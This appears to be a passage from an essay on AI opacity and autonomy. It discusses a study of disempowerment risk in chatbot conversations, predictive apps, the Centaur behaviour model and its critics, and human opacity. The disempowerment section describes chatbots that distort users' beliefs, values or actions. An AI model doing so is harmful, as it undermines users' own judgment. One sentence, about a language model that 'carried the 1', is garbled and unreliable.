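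Khalili (2023), in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*, fears that people will stop asking for the reasons behind decisions that affect their lives. He argues that opaque systems suit users who don't care about these reasons, because anyone who insists on them gets in the way. He says people who stop caring fail to develop their moral capacity. His account of the pressure on users is plausible, but he doesn't show that many of them give in to it. He thinks users can decide wisely without understanding the computation if they have a qualitative account of what using the system would mean for their lives.

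### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for threats to autonomy, using a method intended to protect users' privacy. It looked for "situational disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead users to see reality in a distorted way, make value judgments that aren't authentically theirs, or act against their values.

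Anthropic gives the example of a user going through a rough patch in a relationship. Suppose she describes a quarrel and asks whether her partner is controlling. If the model answers with a firm yes based only on her account, it may distort her beliefs. If it tells her that she should put herself first, and she accepts this without considering whether she agrees, it may distort her values. She might then send him a message the model wrote and later feel that it wasn't what she wanted to say.

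*Who's in Charge?* reports severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with much higher rates on personal subjects such as relationships and lifestyle. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives separate rates for beliefs and actions. The rate for value judgments comes from an unofficial summary, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*.

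| What the conversation might distort | Rate | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

If no conversation is counted twice, these rates add up to about 1 in 700, so the figure of less than one in a thousand presumably applies to each type separately. The rates are also per conversation, and one person may have hundreds of conversations. If each conversation carried the same independent risk of 1 in 700, someone who had 1,000 conversations would have about a 76% chance of at least one severe case. But the cases probably cluster among people who often ask for personal advice, so most users would face a lower risk and some a much higher one.

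The study measured the potential for harm, and conversations alone can't show whether users later regretted what they believed or did. The counts must also depend on automatic classification, since nobody could read 1.5 million conversations. Small errors matter when events are this rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 2,000 harmless conversations would produce about 750 false cases. The results also don't show that opacity was to blame, since a confident friend who had heard only one side of a quarrel could mislead someone in much the same way.

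Many users feel that AI gives them more control. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an in-depth study of 51 daily chatbot users, found that this feeling shaped how they used the systems. These users may be right, since a chatbot can help someone write a complaint or understand a contract that she would otherwise have signed unread. But the feeling alone is weak evidence, because people in Shaw and Nave's experiment also felt more confident when they had a chatbot, although it was wrong about half the time. A better test would be to ask users months later whether they still agree with the beliefs and choices they formed with a chatbot's help, and to compare their answers with those of people who decided without one.

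## What opaque systems do to people's understanding of themselves

Some systems make predictions about the people who use them. Suppose an app with access to an employee's messages, calendar and spending shows an 80% chance that she will leave her job within a year. She had no plans to leave. If the app predicts resignations better than employees themselves do, she has good reason to take the figure seriously. It is less clear what she should do with it, since whether she leaves is largely up to her.

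### Predicting a choice and making it

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes two ways of answering a question about one's own mind. A person can find out what she believes or wants by looking for evidence about herself, as an observer would, or she can make up her mind by thinking about the matter itself. If someone asks whether she believes it will rain tomorrow, she normally thinks about the clouds, not her own past behaviour.

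Moran describes people who know their own attitudes only from evidence as estranged from those attitudes. For example, a therapist might convince a patient that she feels betrayed by her sister, although the patient can't think of anything her sister did wrong. The patient can report the feeling, but she can't defend it or give it up by considering reasons.

The employee has both kinds of question to answer. "Will I leave?" is partly about evidence, including the app's figure, while "Shall I leave?" is about the pay, the work and what else she could do. If a friend asked why she was resigning, "An app put the chance at 80%" wouldn't be a reason. The figure might still prompt her to find one. She would have much more to think about if the app also showed that she had stopped having lunch with her colleagues, because she could then ask herself whether she was unhappy.

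Showing her the number may also make it less accurate. Suppose 80 of every 100 people with her profile leave when they haven't seen a prediction. If the warning leads 15 of those 80 to ask for a raise and stay, only 65 leave. If employers see the figure and give the interesting projects to others, more than 80 could leave. She can learn little about either effect from the app's record unless its developers tested it on people who had seen their predictions.

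Moran's distinction doesn't entitle the employee to ignore the evidence. He borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. Near the gambling table, the gambler sees that his resolution will hold only if he keeps to it, so he can't treat it as a guarantee. But if he treats his past failures as settling the matter, he avoids a decision that is still his to make. The employee also can't treat her intention to stay as a guarantee. If she has left each of her last four jobs within 18 months, she would be unwise to take on a mortgage that depends on this salary.

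Some philosophers doubt that a person can sincerely intend to stay while believing that she probably won't. Berislav Marušić argues in *Evidence and Agency* (2015) that good reasons to do something difficult can sometimes justify her in believing she will do it, even if the evidence suggests that she may well fail. A bank would still be right to go by the evidence. She would probably do best to use the figure when planning around what she is likely to do, but not to count it as a reason for leaving.

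Current systems can predict some of what a particular person will say. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer survey questions as that person would. The model matched people's answers to a long-running survey of American attitudes about 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The paper's headline figure of 85% is the first number divided by the second.

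Given only a person's age, sex, race and politics, the model scored about 71% on the same scale, so much of its success came from what similar people have in common. Choosing an answer in a survey is also very different from quitting a job. And the calculation treats every changed answer as noise, although some people may have reconsidered.

### A model trained on psychology experiments

Psychologists usually want to predict people's choices in order to explain them. They have typically built a separate model for each kind of task, such as choosing between gambles or learning from rewards. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a single model meant to predict behaviour in any experiment someone can describe in words.

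The researchers collected data from 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices, and rewrote each person's session as text. A session might consist of instructions for a game with two slot machines, followed by each choice the person made and the reward it earned. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They left its original weights unchanged and added new ones, equal in number to 0.15% of the originals.

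For the main test, they held back one participant in ten. They scored each model by the probability it gave to what a person did, averaged on a logarithmic scale. For example, a model that gives 0.9 to one actual choice and 0.4 to the next has a typical probability of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. This table shows the published scores as typical probabilities.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before the training | Psychologists' model |
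|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur predicted new participants better than the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments compared. It also did well when a story about magic carpets replaced one about spaceships. Its lead with three slot machines is weaker evidence, because the rival model had been fitted to a game with two, whereas Centaur's training included games with more than three. The last test used questions from a law school admission test. Centaur did better than Llama there, but perhaps not better than guessing evenly, which would give each answer 20% if the questions had five options, as on the real test.

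Centaur predicts a person's next choice from earlier ones in the same session. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data lack information about individual differences, such as age and personality, and come mostly from Western, educated populations. So Centaur is a better guide to how participants behave in a task than to what a particular person is like.

### Whether predicting behaviour explains the mind

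Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Their best argument is a case in which Centaur helped them find an explanation they could understand. Participants had chosen between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generate explanations for the choices. One was that people counted the good ratings and used the most reliable expert only to break ties.

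This rule fitted better than the ones psychologists had considered, but much worse than Centaur. On a measure where lower is better, it scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well. In those cases, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new rule scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and a person can understand it.

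Critics think this kind of success doesn't solve the main problem. Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that nobody has severely tested Centaur, that it lacks the basic limits of human thought, and that predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining it. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that his team found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times very different from people's. O'Grady (2025) reports complaints that it could recall far too many digits and respond at superhuman speed.

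*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that a theory of the mind has to rule out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory allows memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could probably learn either pattern if it were in the data. The paper concludes that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it doesn't specify any mechanism that produces the behaviour.

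Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, give experimental support for part of this. On one well-known learning task, language models that had only looked up information about the task, with no special training on it, came close to Centaur's fit to human behaviour. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a model works as people do. Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for explaining a machine's output by the theory that explains the same output in people.

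Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an order always to choose J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns. The misleading order doesn't seem like a fair test, though, because the rest of the text showed a person who wasn't obeying it, so a good predictor should have ignored it too. A more telling result is that Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on two of the four tasks when given only the sequence of choices. Some of its success evidently comes from habits such as repeating the last choice.

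Such habits can make a poor model look good. Suppose a person plays two slot machines a total of 100 times. The first machine pays more often for the first 50 plays, and the second pays more often after that. She switches to the second machine after play 54. The rule "she will do what she did last time" correctly predicts 98 of her 99 later choices. But if the rule is applied to its own previous predictions instead of her actual choices, it never predicts a switch, which is the one thing the experiment was designed to study.

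Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used a task like this to compare prediction with independent play. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama, but when it played by itself, it adapted less well to the change, and in some runs not at all. The choices it had to predict came from a simple learning model rather than from people, which weakens the comparison. But in a second task, Centaur also failed to reproduce people's important tendency to explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur earned about as much as people in that task and explored to a similar degree, but similar averages can hide differences in when exploration happens.

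So far, Centaur doesn't explain the mind. Psychologists can use it to see how much of people's behaviour is predictable and where their own theories fall short, as they did with the expert ratings. In *The scientific value of explanation and prediction*, Lin (2023) expected criticism of neural network models to encourage work that reconciles prediction with explanation. The work on the expert ratings is a good example, but the explanation there was the short rule, which the researchers had to find and test themselves.

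### Whether people are black boxes too

Nobody can follow all the steps in a human brain either. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) points out that people can be opaque even to themselves.

The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour. In one study, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best, and 40% chose the pair furthest to the right while only 12% chose the pair furthest to the left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their choices with common-sense theories about why people choose things, much as an onlooker would. The language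 model that claimed to have carried the 1 similarly described how people add.

John Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use human opacity to argue that many critics of AI apply a double standard. Their argument is roughly this:

1. People accept decisions from judges and doctors without tracing what happened in their brains.
2. They ask at most for reasons, in terms of what the person believed and was trying to do.
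3. Those reasons may be incomplete, and may hide a bias that the person doesn't know about.
4. So it is unfair to demand that a machine's inner workings be open to view, if it can give explanations as good as those people give.

The shoppers are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they had no good reason to prefer one pair, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. A doctor who says she lowered a dose because of a blood test may well be right. But the argument holds even if people are sometimes right about their reasons, and it is enough to reject the demand for a complete record of a machine's steps, since no human expert could meet that demand.

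One reply is that people share what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a form of life. They have similar bodies and needs, and they learn to use words such as "fair" and "cruel" in the same situations. This helps them anticipate one another's mistakes. Teachers know that neat handwriting can influence a mark, so a school can have essays typed. Nobody would think to hide an odd feature that a network might respond to. But the stocking example shows that people's knowledge of one another has gaps, and people can also learn how a machine tends to behave.

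A second reply is that people can be questioned. Suppose a judge says that she gave a young man a lighter sentence because of his age. Even if his age didn't actually influence her, she has now committed herself to that reason. A lawyer for the next young defendant can quote her, and she will have to treat that defendant the same way or explain the difference. When she gives a reason, she is partly reporting what caused her decision and partly making up her mind, in Moran's sense. A chatbot can also answer questions, but its answer may have no effect on how it decides the next case. Engineers might be able to build a system that keeps to its stated reasons, and testers could check whether it did, so this difference may shrink.

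The judge can also be held to account if she breaks her word, while the company has to answer for the machine. She decides only her own cases, but if every court used the same model, a hidden bias in it would affect defendants everywhere, and they couldn't appeal to a judge with different faults. These differences justify testing machines more strictly and requiring them to act consistently with the reasons they give, but not requiring that someone be able to follow every calculation.

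Comparing people with machines may also affect how people see themselves. In *Assessing deep learning*, Segessenmann, Stadelmann and colleagues (2023) warn against prematurely equating human intelligence with computation. Engineers borrowed the idea of neural networks from biology, and now people often apply technical definitions of intelligence to themselves. Segessenmann and colleagues worry that if people come to think of themselves as machines, they will find it harder to say why human beings deserve a special status. They propose this as a subject for research and don't measure how common this change in self-understanding is. The opacity of human minds is no reason for people to think of themselves as machines, because two opaque systems may work in completely different ways. People can also be worth protecting however well a model predicts them.

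### Whether the world is less intelligible than people thought

Some writers think opaque models have revealed something about the world as well as about people. Weinberger (2023), in *A Plea for Inexplicability*, points out that people who complain that they don't know how machine learning works are admitting that it does work. He thinks it sometimes works because it has found something true that is too complex to explain. On this view, the world is the real black box, and explanations are tools that people use where they are good enough.

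In an essay for Aeon, Weinberger imagines a model of human metabolism called DeepMetab. It might find that a pattern of veins in the eye predicts arthritis, but only if 50 other facts about the patient have certain values, which depend on one another. No doctor could turn this into a rule. He compares it to a motorway pile-up, where every car obeys the laws of physics but nobody can explain why one driver escaped unhurt. He expects people who accept this to be less arrogant about mastering nature and to pay more attention to particular things.

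The history of astronomy is a good reason not to infer too much from a model's success. Uehara's *The Future of the Trilogy of Artificial Intelligence, Science, and Humans* discusses Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe and had each planet move on a small circle whose centre moved round a larger one. His system was wrong, but it predicted the planets about as well as the first Sun-centred ones did, because enough circles on top of circles can approximate almost any repeating path. Anyone who concluded from its success that the heavens were that complicated would have been mistaken, since Kepler later described each orbit with a single ellipse.

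Centaur, a model with billions of weights, is a small modern example. It predicted how people chose between products, but a short rule then predicted their choices equally well. The complexity was in the model, not in the choices. Weinberger allows for such cases, saying that some things are inexplicable only until somebody finds the explanation.

Uehara adds that astronomers could inspect Ptolemy's circles, but people may be unable to tell whether a network contains something similar. He discusses the worry of the philosophers Makoto Kureha and Minao Kukita that AI could produce an "alien science" that no longer favours simple theories. People might then be cut off from science and have to accept its results like those of an oracle. Uehara himself is fairly hopeful. He expects AI to bring people closer to science by opening up new fields, for example by combining research on brains and on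 networks.

Mathematics supports Weinberger up to a point. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records of 1,000 coin tosses, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ descriptions that are less than 990 binary digits long. So fewer than one record in 1,000 can have a description that short, and most have no significant pattern. But the things that AI systems predict well must have some pattern, because a model can't predict new cases without one to learn. People may still be unable to grasp the pattern if it is too long. They can show that it is short enough by finding a short description, as Kepler did, but they can't rule one out just because a long search has failed.
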